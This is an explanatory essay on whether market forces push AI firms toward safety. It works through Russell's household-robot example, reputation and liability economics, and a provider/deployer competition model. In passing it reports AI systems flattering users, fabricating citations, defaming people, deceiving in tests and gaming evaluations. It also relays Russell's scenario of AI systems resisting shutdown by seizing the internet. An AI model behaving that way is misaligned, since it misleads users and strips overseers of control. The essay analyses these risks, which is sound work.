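# Market incentives for AI that respects human values, and public trust after a visible failure

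## The argument that one bad robot would ruin the industry

Value alignment is the problem of building machines whose objectives match what people actually want. Most research on it is technical, but there is also an economic argument. According to this argument, companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) to the public have strong commercial reasons to build systems that respect human values, because one shocking failure could drive customers away from the whole industry. If that is right, much of the pressure for safe AI will come from the market, and governments will have less to do.

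Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard textbook on AI, made the argument in one sentence of his June 2016 Scientific American article, *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* He imagined a poorly designed domestic robot that cooks the family cat for dinner because its design ignores the fact that the cat's sentimental value outweighs its nutritional value. After that, he wrote, "the domestic robot industry will be out of business." Russell repeated the sentence almost unchanged in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of the book *The Next Step: Exponential Life*.

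### What the robot got wrong

Northeastern University's *Building a better robot (that won't feed you the cat)* describes a talk in which Russell told students a longer version of the story. The children are hungry, the fridge is empty, and the robot's cameras pick up the cat. Cooking the cat would accomplish the robot's task of feeding the children. The fault is in the objective, which left out something so obvious to the family that nobody thought to mention it. Russell compared this to King Midas, who got exactly the golden touch he asked for and nearly starved. He told the students that a designer can add an exception for every blunder he foresees, but cannot foresee all the solutions that a more intelligent machine might find.

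Russell's remedy is a robot that aims only at what humans value, starts out uncertain what that is, and learns from human behaviour. Such a robot would phone the mother to ask whether it may cook the cat. Its uncertainty gives it a reason to ask. Let p be the robot's estimate of the probability that the family would be horrified. Let B be the value of dinner if they are content, L the harm if they are horrified, and c the inconvenience of a phone call. Cooking without asking is worth (1 − p)B − pL on average. Calling first is worth (1 − p)B − c, since the robot then cooks only after a yes. So calling is better whenever pL is greater than c. A robot with a fixed objective in effect has p set at zero, so it never calls. Russell and his colleagues study a much richer version of this as a two-player game in which the human knows what is valuable, the robot does not, and the robot receives the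 same payoff as the human.

The manufacturer faces a similar calculation. Its c is the engineering work plus the irritation of customers whose robot keeps phoning them. Its L is the bad press and the lost sales that follow. Russell's slides illustrate the bad press with a mock newspaper headline, "Deranged Robot Cooks Kitty for Family Dinner".

### Why Russell found this encouraging

Russell gave two practical reasons for thinking that his approach could work. Machines could learn from the vast written and filmed record of people doing things and other people reacting, and the economic incentives were, in his words, "very strong" and "near-term". The timing matters because in 2016 Russell thought there were probably decades in which to plan for superintelligent machines, but household robots would come sooner, and nobody could sell them without solving a small version of the same problem.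 In the slides for his talk *Provably Beneficial AI*, he makes the point about systems far short of human intelligence by asking whether all photo misclassifications are equally serious. An image classifier that counts every error equally will attach a demeaning label to a person as readily as it confuses two breeds of dog, although customers do not regard those mistakes as equivalent.

Russell also gave the example of digital assistants, which he expected to become a significant market before the end of the 2010s. He saw "obvious benefits" in an assistant that adapts quickly to its owner's complex preferences. Companies have a reason to build this even without a disaster, because an assistant that knows its owner dislikes early meetings is a better product than one that doesn't, and its maker earns something from that with every sale.

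All of this supports the conclusion that companies will want to pay for research on learning human values, which is a much weaker claim than that commercial pressure will make AI safe.

In the same chapter, Russell extends the point of the cat story to a real industry, nuclear power. Critics had complained that talk of danger ignores the benefits of AI. He replied that the benefits of nuclear power had largely failed to materialise "precisely because of insufficient attention paid to containment risks" at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, the sites of reactor accidents in 1979 and 1986. Other factors may also have held nuclear power back, but Russell drew the lesson that an industry that neglects safety can lose its market as well as harm people.

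### Three claims in one sentence

The cat argument makes three claims, any of which could be false while the others are true. The first is that buyers notice aligned behaviour and reward it. The second is that one visible failure, meaning a harmful act that the public hears of and can attribute to a product or company, damages the whole industry. The third is that firms therefore invest enough in safety, whether through money, staff, computing power or delayed releases.

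Value-aligned behaviour respects what the people affected by an AI system care about, including what they did not think to specify. For example, a travel assistant told to find the cheapest flight might point out that the flight lands at four in the morning and the traveller has a baby with her. She will probably notice this help, and may well use the assistant again. Economists call such a product an experience good because buyers learn its quality by using it. Dictation software is a clear case, since anyone who uses it for a week knows how often it gets words wrong.

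Buyers of a credence good cannot judge its quality even after using it, and much of what chatbots produce is closer to this kind of good. Russell described a case in written evidence to the US Senate in July 2023, published as *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*. A medical researcher asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to summarise how common harmful reactions to opioids are. The "entirely believable" answer cited four references, but three did not support the claims and the fourth did not exist. The researcher had the training to discover this, but a patient who asked the same question would quite possibly have been satisfied with the answer. A company has little reason to fix such errors if its customers are satisfied.

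Even a buyer who can judge a product perfectly well may consider only her own interests. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who are neither buyer nor seller. When ChatGPT falsely stated that an Australian mayor had been convicted of paying bribes, the harm fell on the mayor, whether or not he had ever used the product. Russell told the senators that many users "may have little interest in preventing risks to others". In his talk at Northeastern University, he described a robot that delays plane flights to suit its owner's dinner plans, and another that abandons the family to help impoverished people in Sudan. The first robot's owner might be delighted with it, but it is hard to imagine anyone paying for the second.

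Russell thinks that machines loyal only to their owners are unacceptable. The economist Robin Hanson criticized that position in *Russell's Human Compatible*, a review of Russell's 2019 book. Buyers pay for loyalty, and this counts against the market only if Russell is right. In that case, buyers reward only part of what alignment requires, and sometimes they reward its opposite.

Russell has since supplied evidence against the hopeful reading of his own assistant example. In an interview with the Estonian broadcaster ERR, summarised in English in Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026), he warned that developers train chatbots to please users, so the chatbots may tell people what they want to hear even when it is false. He wants systems that put humanity's interests ahead of the individual user's when information is lacking. In his Senate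 testimony, he made a related complaint about social media recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see in their feeds. These systems maximise clicks or engagement, and theoretical work and simulations suggest that they do it partly by making users more predictable. He acknowledged that this evidence is incomplete because the platforms' secrecy has prevented large-scale experiments. But these products are commercially successful, so if he is right about them, companies can prosper for years by serving users' impulses at the expense of users' interests.

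Whether one failure damages the whole industry depends on whom the public blames. Many AI products involve two companies. The provider builds a general AI model and sells access to it, and the deployer builds a product on that model for end customers. In early 2023 a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 inside Microsoft's search engine Bing told the *New York Times* journalist Kevin Roose at great length that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. OpenAI was the provider and Microsoft the deployer. Readers of that story could think worse of Microsoft, of OpenAI, or of chatbots generally. Only the last reaction fits the cat argument. If people blame a single brand, its rivals may even gain customers. Russell called Microsoft's response panicked, but Microsoft limited conversations to five prompts, a much milder outcome than going out of business.

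People may also lose trust in a product and keep using it. Trust is the belief that a system or company will behave well, while reliance is actual use. The testimony mentions millions of people who rely on chatbots as their main emotional contact and can be left bereft by a software update. One of them can stop believing that the company means well and still open the app every evening. Russell's cat example favors the argument because the family can return the robot and cook for itself.

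Even if buyers are observant and one scandal would ruin the whole industry, firms may still spend too little on preventing it. A company whose entire value depends on one product does have a strong reason to spend heavily on avoiding ruin. But its own care protects it only partly if a careless competitor can bring down the industry anyway. And no company can lose more than it is worth, however much harm it causes.

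Russell's nuclear example supports the claim that accidents can destroy an industry's market, but it is evidence against the claim about investment. On his account, the prospect of losing that market did not lead the industry to pay enough attention to containment beforehand. In the same chapter, he listed nuclear power, tobacco and global warming as areas where people had kept quiet about risks for fear of losing funding. An industry afraid of losing public confidence can respond by making its products safer or by talking less about the dangers.

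### Russell on competition since 2023

Russell's 2023 testimony treats economic incentives mainly as a source of danger. He put the value of general-purpose AI, meaning systems that match or exceed people in every relevant respect, at about 14 quadrillion dollars, and called the prize "a gigantic magnet" whose pull strengthens as developers get closer. Until someone develops provably safe AI, he told the senators, "only regulation and a pervasive culture of safety can prevent serious harm." He also proposed that systems that behave unacceptably, for instance by defaming real people, should leave the market at once, possibly with fines for the provider. In the cat story, customers drove the product off the market. In a second submission to the Senate that December, *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), he said developers should have to prove to regulators that their systems are safe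 before release, as makers of aircraft and medicines must.

Russell's later interviews give a reason why firms cannot simply choose to be careful. *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (Whitworth, 2025) reports that the head of a large AI company, whom Russell would not name, told him that no company can leave the race on its own and that only government can stop it. The same executive did not expect effective regulation without a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. The Straits Times' *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert* reports that Russell said in February 2026 that he believed the heads of all the main AI companies wanted to "disarm" but that investors would fire any who did so unilaterally. This is second-hand testimony, and an executive who says that only governments can stop the race is also excusing his own part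 in it. Still, it describes a pressure that the cat argument leaves out, which is that investors can punish a company for caution right away, before any failure has led customers to punish carelessness.

By September 2026 some of those executives were publicly calling for restraint. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had proposed pacing development of the most advanced models. Russell replied, in NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, that slowing down was like driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. He wanted a barrier that no system could pass until its developer had shown that it had the necessary safety properties, and he read Amodei's essay as asking for the same thing. Soon afterwards OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed it was deceptive. "I think it's about time," Russell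 told The Information, in *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. So a company can hold back a product before customers have seen it fail, though one such decision is little evidence of whether companies do so often enough.

Russell has shifted his emphasis more than he has retracted the argument. *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* already mentioned "relentless scientific and economic pressure" to build more capable systems, and the cat argument concerned household products, whereas most of his recent warnings concern superintelligence. But the expected time between household robots and superintelligence has shrunk. In November 2026 Russell put human-level general AI one to four years away, according to Mint's *AI could hold humanity hostage to survive*, which leaves little time for anyone to learn from the household robot market first.

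He also described a public reaction to failure that ends very differently from the one in 2016. In this scenario, AI systems shut down American air traffic control for several weeks, people lose patience, and the government tries to close the companies responsible. The systems resist, perhaps by taking over the internet, so stopping them would require shutting the internet down. Russell estimated that this would cost tens of trillions of dollars and probably kill thousands or even millions of people as supply chains collapsed.

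## Theory: when a good reputation pays for careful design

Russell assumes in his cat story that the robot's maker loses more from the scandal than it saved on the design. Economists have been comparing those two amounts since the 1970s, mostly with ordinary products such as clothes and washing machines in mind. In their models, careful design is profitable only under certain conditions, which are precise enough to apply to a robot or a chatbot.

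### What reputation adds to a single sale

Suppose a household robot costs 12 to make with a careful design and 8 with a careless one. Buyers would pay up to 20 for a careful robot and 10 for a careless one, but they can't tell the two apart when they buy, so they offer the same price for either. At any such price, the maker earns 4 more by being careless. Buyers who realize this will offer only 10, so nobody makes a careful robot. Both buyer and maker would have been better off trading a careful robot at 15.

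The economist George Akerlof described the general problem in 1970 with the example of used cars. The owner knows whether his car is bad (a "lemon"), but the buyer does not, so buyers offer a price that reflects the average car. Owners of good cars find the offer too low and keep them, which lowers the average quality and then the price again. Wikisum's notes on Akerlof's article list the usual remedies, including warranties, brand names, certification and licensing.

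Brand names can help because a company hopes to sell to the same people again. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when that hope is enough to keep a firm from cheating. They assumed no legal enforcement and managers who place no value on honesty for its own sake. They also assumed that once a firm cheats one customer, every customer knows by the next period and stops buying. Even then, cheating is profitable if competition has driven the price down to the cost of making a good product, because a firm that makes no profit on future sales loses nothing when they stop. Firms maintain quality only if customers pay a premium above cost, which Klein and Leffler compare to "protection money", large enough that the future profits lost by cheating are worth more than the one-time gain.

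The same reasoning explains why shops pay for expensive signs and for carpets cut to fit one building. A firm cannot recover this money if its customers leave, so the spending works as collateral for its promises. An AI company's spending on its brand works the same way, but its data centres are weaker collateral because it could rent them to a competitor.

### How often a lapse must come to light

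In Klein and Leffler's model, customers always discover poor quality. Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, also derived a price premium that deters firms from cutting quality, and noted that it repays them for building a reputation. An earlier version, Shapiro (1980), *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, allowed for buyers who fail to notice poor quality even after using the product, with safety features as the example. This case matters most for AI, and a small calculation shows how much depends on whether buyers notice.

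Suppose a robot maker sells one robot per period at a price of 20. Its profit is 8 if it designs the robot carefully and 12 if it doesn't. Each period's profit is worth 0.9 times as much as the same profit one period earlier, and the business ends if the public discovers careless design. If the maker is always careful, the business is worth 8 + 0.9 × 8 + 0.81 × 8 + … = 8/(1 − 0.9) = 80. If it is always careless and the public finds out with probability d in each period, it earns 12 now and continues with probability 1 − d, so the business is worth 12/(1 − 0.9(1 − d)).

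| Chance of detection per period | Value of careless design | Value of careful design |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 120 | 80 |
| 1% | 110 | 80 |
| 5.6% | 80 | 80 |
| 10% | 63 | 80 |
| 50% | 22 | 80 |

Care is better when 80 is greater than 12/(0.1 + 0.9d), which simplifies to 8 + 72d > 12. So d must exceed 4/72, or about 5.6%. At that rate, a careless maker lasts eighteen periods on average before anyone catches it.

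Shapiro's formula gives the same threshold, which is the saving from carelessness divided by the profit on a careful sale (here 4/8), multiplied by (1 − 0.9)/0.9. A thinner profit margin therefore raises the threshold. If the price fell to 13, care would pay only if the chance of detection were above 44%. If the public had only a 1% chance per period of discovering carelessness, the price would have to be about 56 for care to pay, but buyers in this example will pay no more than 20.

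### Cooked cats and quiet manipulation

The chance of detection depends on whether careless design leads to an incident, whether anyone notices, and whether they can trace it to the maker. If a household robot cooks the family's cat, the family will notice that the cat is missing and know what was cooked, and the brand name on the robot identifies the maker. Detection also becomes more likely as sales grow. If a careless design gives each robot a one-in-10,000 chance of such an incident per period, a maker with 1,000 robots in use has nearly a 10% chance of at least one, which is above the threshold. With 100,000 robots in use, at least one is almost certain. The market argument for careful design is therefore strong for failures like this, and it doesn't depend on regulators or conscientious managers.

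Subtle manipulation is harder to detect. A recommender system that gradually makes its users more predictable never produces an incident that anyone could report. Neither does sycophancy, an assistant's habit of agreeing with or flattering its user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. The user cannot see what she would have believed or done with a more honest assistant, and she may well enjoy the flattery. Having millions of users does not make detection more likely, because none of them notices anything wrong. Somebody would have to compare large groups of users to find the effect, and the companies hold the data. The chance of detection could easily be under 1% per period, in which case the careless business is worth about 110, compared with 80 for the careful one.

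This understates the temptation because it includes only the money that manipulation saves on design. If flattery also raises the price people will pay from 20 to 22, careless design earns 14 per period and the threshold rises to 8.3%.

Shapiro's working paper also covers harm that the public is certain to discover, and careless design can still be more profitable if discovery takes long enough. In the example, suppose the public finds out after a fixed number of periods. Careful design makes more money if that happens after ten periods, but careless design makes more if it happens after eleven. If emotional dependence on chatbots takes many years to do visible damage, a company can know that the public will find out and still make more money by ignoring the problem.

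The example also makes the harsh assumption that a detected lapse ends the business. Microsoft carried on after Bing's chatbot told Kevin Roose to leave his wife. If a company permanently loses a tenth of its customers after each detected lapse, care is profitable only when the chance of detection exceeds 56%. If it loses a twentieth, care is unprofitable even when detection is certain. Klein and Leffler noted that forgetful customers, and new ones who never heard about past cheating, make cheating more profitable. A fast-growing market has many new customers, but growth also makes future sales more valuable, which gives a firm more to lose.

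Careful design is also imperfect, especially in AI. If a careful system still has some chance of a visible failure that would ruin its maker, care protects the maker less. Each percentage point of risk that care cannot remove raises the threshold by one and a half points, so with an unavoidable risk of 2%, careful design pays only if the careless system's chance of detection is at least 8.6%.

The threshold also depends heavily on how far ahead the company looks. If the company values next period's profit half as much as this period's, the threshold is 50%. Klein and Leffler discuss the extreme case, in which everybody knows when a firm will close. The firm has no reason to provide quality in its last period, so customers won't pay for quality then. That removes the reason to provide it in the period before, and so on back to the start. The argument fails if nobody knows the closing date,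 as is usually the case. But a company has less reason to protect its reputation for later profits if it expects to run out of money in a year, or expects the next few years of AI development to settle who dominates the industry.

Size, by contrast, can strengthen a firm's incentive to be careful. Rasmusen (2012), in *Leveraging of Reputation through Umbrella Branding*, showed that a firm with a monopoly on at least one product can use its reputation there to make its promises about other products credible. If a detected lapse in the robot business would also destroy 320 of value in the maker's other businesses, the threshold falls from 5.6% to 1.1%. A technology giant that puts its name on a chatbot may therefore have much stronger reasons for care than a start-up with the same chatbot, if angry chatbot users would abandon the giant's other products.

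### When one firm's failure ruins all of them

In these examples a lapse destroys only the careless company. Klein and Leffler assumed that customers know which firm made what, and they explain why in a footnote. If customers cannot tell firms apart, one firm's poor quality reduces future sales for every firm in the industry, and the firm at fault bears only part of the cost. The industry then has a collective reputation, shared by all its members. Russell's sentence about the domestic robot industry going out of business describes this situation.

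Suppose there are five robot makers, each worth 100, and a failure by any of them would end the industry. One maker can pay for tests that reduce the risk of such a failure by one percentage point. The tests are worth 1 to that maker and 5 to the industry. If they cost 3, paying for them would benefit the industry as a whole but lose the maker money.

The problem remains if every maker can buy the same tests for its own robots. If all five buy them, each pays 3 for a five-point reduction in risk, which is worth 5. A maker that skips its own tests while the other four pay does better still, because it gets a four-point reduction for nothing. Each maker does best by leaving the tests to the others, so nobody buys them. A single company that owned all five businesses, worth 500 in total, would buy every test.

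In a market where customers blame only the firm at fault and switch to its rivals, the careless firm still loses 100, so it has no less reason to be careful. But there are no longer losses at other firms for it to ignore, and each of its four rivals may even gain 25. Being careful is also more rewarding in this market, because a careful firm can sell to customers who leave a careless one.

In the shared-loss market, by contrast, careless rivals give a firm less reason to be careful, because their failures could wipe out the future profits that its care protects. If the maker whose careful business was worth 80 also faces a 10% chance per period that a rival's failure ends the industry, next period's profit counts for 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, and the detection threshold rises from 5.6% to 11.7%.

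The market therefore protects people least in the most dramatic version of the cat story. If Russell was right that one scandal would finish the whole industry, each firm has too little reason to prevent it. A firm has much more reason to prevent a scandal that would only send its customers to a competitor. Real cases probably lie somewhere in between, and researchers have begun to measure how far people extend their blame from one AI system to others.

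### How distrust can last

A damaged collective reputation may also be hard to repair. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1993) models a group whose members deal with a new client in each period. The client knows how the group generally behaves, but if a member has cheated before, the client only sometimes learns of it. The client can offer the member a valuable task that requires trust or a less valuable but safer one. Some members are always honest and some always cheat, and the model focuses on the rest, who are opportunists.

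Let G be an opportunist's immediate gain from cheating, B what he earns from the task that requires trust, b what he earns from the safer one, x the chance that a client learns of his cheating, and δ the weight he gives to the next period. In the simplest version, he stays honest only if G is less than δx(B − b), which is what he expects to lose later by cheating. But the same group can settle into either an honest state or a corrupt one. If clients distrust the whole group, they offer the safer task even to members with no known lapses. Opportunists then earn nothing extra by staying honest, so they cheat, and the clients' distrust is justified.

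Tirole also found conditions under which a single bad period pushes an honest group into the corrupt state permanently. Those who cheated in that period have tainted records and keep cheating. Clients cannot tell newcomers from those who cheated, so newcomers face years of suspicion however they behave and decide that honesty is not worth it. Their cheating gives clients reason to suspect the next newcomers. A crackdown that lasts one period has no lasting effect.

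Tirole was thinking mainly of corrupt officials, and he applied a related model to the workers within a firm. He did not model competing companies, so applying his results to AI developers is an extension. If the results carry over, they support Russell's view that a scandal could do lasting damage. They also give reason to doubt that a scandal would teach the surviving companies to be careful, because once people assume that every chatbot manipulates them, a company that builds an honest one has trouble charging extra for it.

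In Tirole's model of a firm, customers judge the firm as a whole, and the firm protects its reputation by dismissing bad workers whom customers never see. An industry has no manager who can dismiss a careless company. A trade association could do so if it controlled something its members needed, such as a certificate that customers insisted on.

### Harm to people who never bought the product

The only punishment in these models is that customers stop buying, which does nothing for outsiders like the defamed Australian mayor. The standard answer is liability, because a company has a financial reason to prevent harm to outsiders if a court will make it pay for that harm.

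But liability depends on detection as much as reputation does, since people who do not know that a product has harmed them do not sue. Even when victims do know, the company may not have enough money to compensate them. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, separate these two problems, which earlier writers had often treated as one. The distinction is useful for AI because the main difficulty is detection in cases of manipulation and inability to pay in cases of catastrophe.

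*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses cases where the harm exceeds the assets of whoever caused it. Let x be the amount a company spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident, and L the loss if it happens. The best x for society minimises x + p(x)L. A company with assets y can pay at most y, so if y is less than L, it behaves as if the loss were only y. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 treats liability of $100,000 the same as liability of $30,000.

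Suppose a robot maker worth 100 could cause 1,000 of harm, and tests that cost 3 would lower the risk from 2% to 1%. The tests would prevent 10 of expected harm. But the maker can never pay more than 100, so the tests would save it only 1 in expected damages, and it would not buy them. The maker would have to be worth at least 300 for the tests to pay for themselves.

Limited assets also distort the decision whether to sell the product at all. If the untested robot brings its maker a profit of 8, the expected harm of 20 is a good reason not to sell it. But the maker expects to pay only 2 in damages, so it sells the robot anyway. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets considering a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

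A large AI company could compensate many owners for the loss of a cat. Limited assets matter more for small deployers, and for disasters on the scale of Russell's internet shutdown, which no company could pay for. Once the potential damage exceeds what a company could pay, the prospect of even greater damage gives it no additional reason to prevent the disaster.

The type of liability makes some difference. Under strict liability, a company pays whenever it causes harm, while under the negligence rule it pays only if it took too little care. Shavell showed that negligence gives a company with limited assets a stronger incentive to take care, because proper care frees it from liability instead of only making an accident less likely. In the robot example, the tests would save the maker all of its expected damages, so the maker would buy them once it was worth 150 instead of 300. The negligence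 rule requires a court that can decide what proper care is, which is much easier for a car's brakes than for a chatbot's training.

### What insurance can and cannot add

A company with limited assets has little reason to buy insurance, even though an insurer can pay for harm that would bankrupt the company. Shavell points out that if someone with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium pays for losses that he would otherwise have left to his victims.

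The law can make insurance compulsory. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) gives the example of a person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1,000,000 of harm. Uninsured, his expected liability is $1,000. If he has to buy $500,000 of cover, he pays a $5,000 premium, which gives him a much better idea of what his activity costs other people. Insurance can also give him more reason to be careful. Lowering the risk by a tenth of a percentage point saves him $100 in expected liability if he is uninsured, and $500 in premium if he is insured.

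This works only if the insurer can observe how careful he is. If it cannot, it charges him the same premium whatever he does, and insurance weakens his incentive because the insurer pays for his accidents. In the 1986 paper, Shavell describes a utility worth $200 million that must buy a billion-dollar policy for its nuclear plant. If the insurer cannot tell how well the utility trains its operators, the utility may spend less on training than it would have with its own $200 million at risk. In his model, a company that must buy full coverage from an insurer that cannot observe its care will take no care at all.

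AI developers may be closer to the unfavourable case. An insurer can check that a company has installed a filter or hired a testing team, but it also needs to know whether the system behaves well. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that reliable safety testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the evaluations. An insurer that relies on such tests could give a discount to a developer whose system passes them but behaves badly in real use.

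Governments could instead require a company to have a minimum amount of assets before doing something dangerous. This doesn't weaken anyone's incentives, but it shuts out small firms whose products would do more good than harm. Shavell also considers making a richer party liable for what a poorer one does. For AI, that could mean holding a large provider liable when a small deployer's product causes harm. He thinks such a rule reduces risk to the extent that the richer party has assets at stake and can control the other's conduct. A provider can cut off a deployer's access or restrict what the model will do for it, but may know little about how the deployer uses the model from day to day.

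### Warranties, certificates and minimum standards

A warranty makes the seller pay when the product fails, which helps with defects that a customer can notice and prove. Shapiro gives the example of a washing machine that the buyer expects to last ten years but that has only a one-year guarantee. For the other nine years, poor quality costs the maker nothing under the guarantee. Klein and Leffler add that guarantees are expensive to draft and to enforce in court, so customers often also rely on the company's reputation as assurance that it will honour them. A family could easily claim on a warranty against cooking the cat, but the claim would not bring the cat back. A warranty doesn't help a user whose assistant has misled her without her noticing, because she will never make a claim.

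Certification addresses the detection problem more directly, because an expert examines what customers cannot. In the robot example, suppose customers alone have a 1% chance per period of discovering careless design. If a certifier independently has a 5% chance and publishes what he finds, the total rises to just under 6%, which is enough to make careful design profitable. The certifier can miss most offenders, but he has to be honest and competent, and customers are hardly better at judging certifiers than at judging robots. If the companies he inspects also pay his fees, he has a reason to be careless himself. A certifier of AI also faces the insurer's problem of unreliable tests.

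A legal minimum standard, if a regulator can enforce it, reduces what a company can save by being careless. If the cheapest design the law allows costs 11 instead of 8, the saving falls from 4 to 1 and the detection threshold from 5.6% to 1.4%. Reputation can then keep companies careful even if the public detects carelessness much less often. Buyers who want high quality gain, because a smaller premium is now enough to keep sellers honest, but buyers who would have been content with the cheap version can no longer get it. Shapiro found that established firms with good reputations also lose, since part of a good reputation's value comes from how bad the alternatives are. Even a careful company may therefore have a financial reason to oppose a higher standard.

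## Theory: what competition does to safety spending

The robot makers in the earlier examples charged a fixed price and affected each other mainly by failing. Real competitors also cut prices, improve their products and hurry to release them. A company that makes its AI safer may win customers from a rival, which is a reason to spend more on safety. But rivals also reduce the profit that a good reputation protects, and a company that pauses for more tests may lose its lead to one that doesn't. Researchers have modelled all of these effects, but they disagree about whether competition makes AI safer, mainly because they assume different things about what safety does for the company that pays for it.

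### One provider and several competing deployers

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the most favourable account of competition. It models one provider that sells access to a language model to several competing deployers. In the paper's example, the deployers are travel agencies that use the model in their customer-service chatbots. An agency's reputation would suffer if its chatbot gave a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

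The game has four stages. First, the provider decides how much safety training to do. Each deployer then bargains with the provider over the fee for access. Next, each deployer decides how much safety training to add for its own product. Finally, the deployers choose how much to sell. Tsoy works backwards from the last stage, because a company deciding on safety training has to anticipate its earnings from later sales.

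A deployer's cost of serving a customer, before the access fee, is c = a + b/N^β. N is the effective amount of safety data behind its product, and a is the cost that would remain with unlimited data, including accidents that training cannot prevent. The extra cost with only one unit of data is b, and β determines how quickly that extra cost falls as data increases. Suppose a and b are both 0.2 and β is 0.5. One unit of data then gives a cost of 0.4, four units give 0.3, and sixteen give 0.25. The formula resembles machine learning scaling laws, which relate a model's errors to the amount of training data.

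The effective amount of data is N = k + n^ρ, where k is the deployer's own data and n is the provider's. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data is less relevant to a business than the business's own data. If ρ is 0.5, a hundred of the provider's examples are worth ten of the deployer's own. But the provider's examples help every deployer, while the data of a single deployer, such as a travel agency, helps only that deployer.

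Tsoy has in mind failings such as toxic language, unqualified advice and help with misconduct, which more training can reduce. A failing enters the formula only if it costs the deployer money, and undetected manipulation does not.

### How one firm's safety takes business from another

In the last stage, the deployers compete under the standard Cournot model, in which each firm chooses a quantity and prices fall as total sales rise. Let m be the number of deployers and γ the substitutability of their products, from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. Firm i sells

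q_i = [2 − γ − (2 + γ(m − 2))c_i + γ × (the sum of its rivals' costs)] / [(2 − γ)(2 + γ(m − 1))]

where the costs now include any access fee charged per use. For a market of size one, its profit is q_i², before it pays for safety data or a flat subscription.

With two firms and a substitutability of 0.5, this simplifies to (1.5 − 2 × own cost + 0.5 × rival's cost)/3.75. If both firms have costs of 0.4, each sells 0.24 and earns 0.0576. If firm A's safety spending then cuts its cost to 0.3, it sells 0.293 and earns 0.0860, while firm B's sales fall to 0.227 and its profit to 0.0514.

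| Who spends on safety | A's profit | B's profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0576 | 0.0576 | 0.1152 |
| A only | 0.0860 | 0.0514 | 0.1374 |
| Both | 0.0784 | 0.0784 | 0.1568 |

These profits do not include the cost of the safety measures. A gains 0.0284 by spending, but the industry gains only 0.0222, because the other 0.0062 comes out of B's profit, an effect economists call business stealing. If the safety measures cost 0.025, A will buy them even though the two firms together lose money. B will then buy them too, since catching up raises its profit by 0.0270. Each firm ends up with 0.0534 after paying for safety, down from 0.0576 at the start. Customers are better off, since the price falls from 0.64 to 0.58 and the product has fewer accidents.

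Tsoy shows that this holds generally in his model. Competing deployers invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. They may also invest more than is best for customers and companies combined, but only if γ²(m − 1) + γ is greater than 2. With a substitutability (γ) of 0.5, that takes at least eight deployers (m). This measure of welfare leaves out the harm accidents do to customers. Including that harm raises the best level of safety if training can prevent most of it.

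A firm doesn't necessarily invest more in safety when it has more rivals, because rivals take some of the sales over which it spreads the cost of safety data. If β is 0.5 and deployers do at least some of the training themselves, Tsoy's formulas imply that each of two competitors aims for an amount of effective data about 10% below a monopolist's. With ten competitors, each aims for about half the monopolist's amount. Each competing firm spends more than it would if they could all agree on a budget, but it may spend less than a monopolist.

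Business stealing also requires customers to blame the right firm. If they cannot tell A from B, A's safety spending benefits B as well, and the shared-loss problem of the five robot makers returns.

### Why the provider may spend too little

In Tsoy's main case, the provider has no legal liability and suffers no direct reputational loss when a deployer's chatbot misbehaves. It still has a reason to train a safer model, because a deployer will pay more for one that causes it fewer accidents. Each provider and deployer negotiate their fee separately, taking the other deals as given, and divide the gain from access according to bargaining power. With a flat subscription, a provider with half the bargaining power receives half of what the deployer gains but pays the whole cost of its safety training.

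Suppose some extra training would cost the provider 30 and be worth 10 to each of five deployers, or 50 in total. The provider can recover only 25 through higher fees, so it does not do the training. The deployers would be willing to pay for it jointly, but none will pay for it alone, since each negotiates only its own fee.

This makes safety more expensive, but it doesn't always make the products less safe. As long as the deployers do some safety training of their own, they make up exactly for whatever the provider leaves out, though wastefully, because each has to collect its own data. If the provider's bargaining power and ρ are both 0.5, the provider collects only a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry, but customers still get the same level of safety.

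When deployers rely entirely on the provider, its choice affects customers, but it receives only part of the benefit of its training. This pushes its spending below the level that is best for the industry. Business stealing pushes spending up, because deployers will pay more for safety that wins customers from rivals than that safety is worth to the industry. With two deployers, a substitutability of 0.5 and flat subscriptions, the provider spends too little unless it has more than 75% of the bargaining power.

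Tsoy finds that if the law only moves some existing liability from deployers to the provider, the provider raises its fees to cover it and safety stays the same. Additional fines can increase safety, but they also reduce everyone's profit from using AI, which reduces the sales that justify safety spending. He also argues that competition between providers would lower access fees without changing safety investment, as long as switching providers is costly for deployers. His analysis does not include a race between providers to release the most capable model.

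Tsoy says he is modelling lower-impact errors, not catastrophes. He also assumes that deployers are alike and that AI doesn't lower costs enough for one firm to drive the others out. These assumptions are reasonable for travel agencies with unreliable chatbots, but less so when an accident could end the whole industry or when the company with the best AI could take over the market.

### How a weak safety rule can backfire

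In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard never reduces safety, although a very strict one may lead companies to give up on AI. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) found that a weak standard can reduce safety if it applies only to the deployer.

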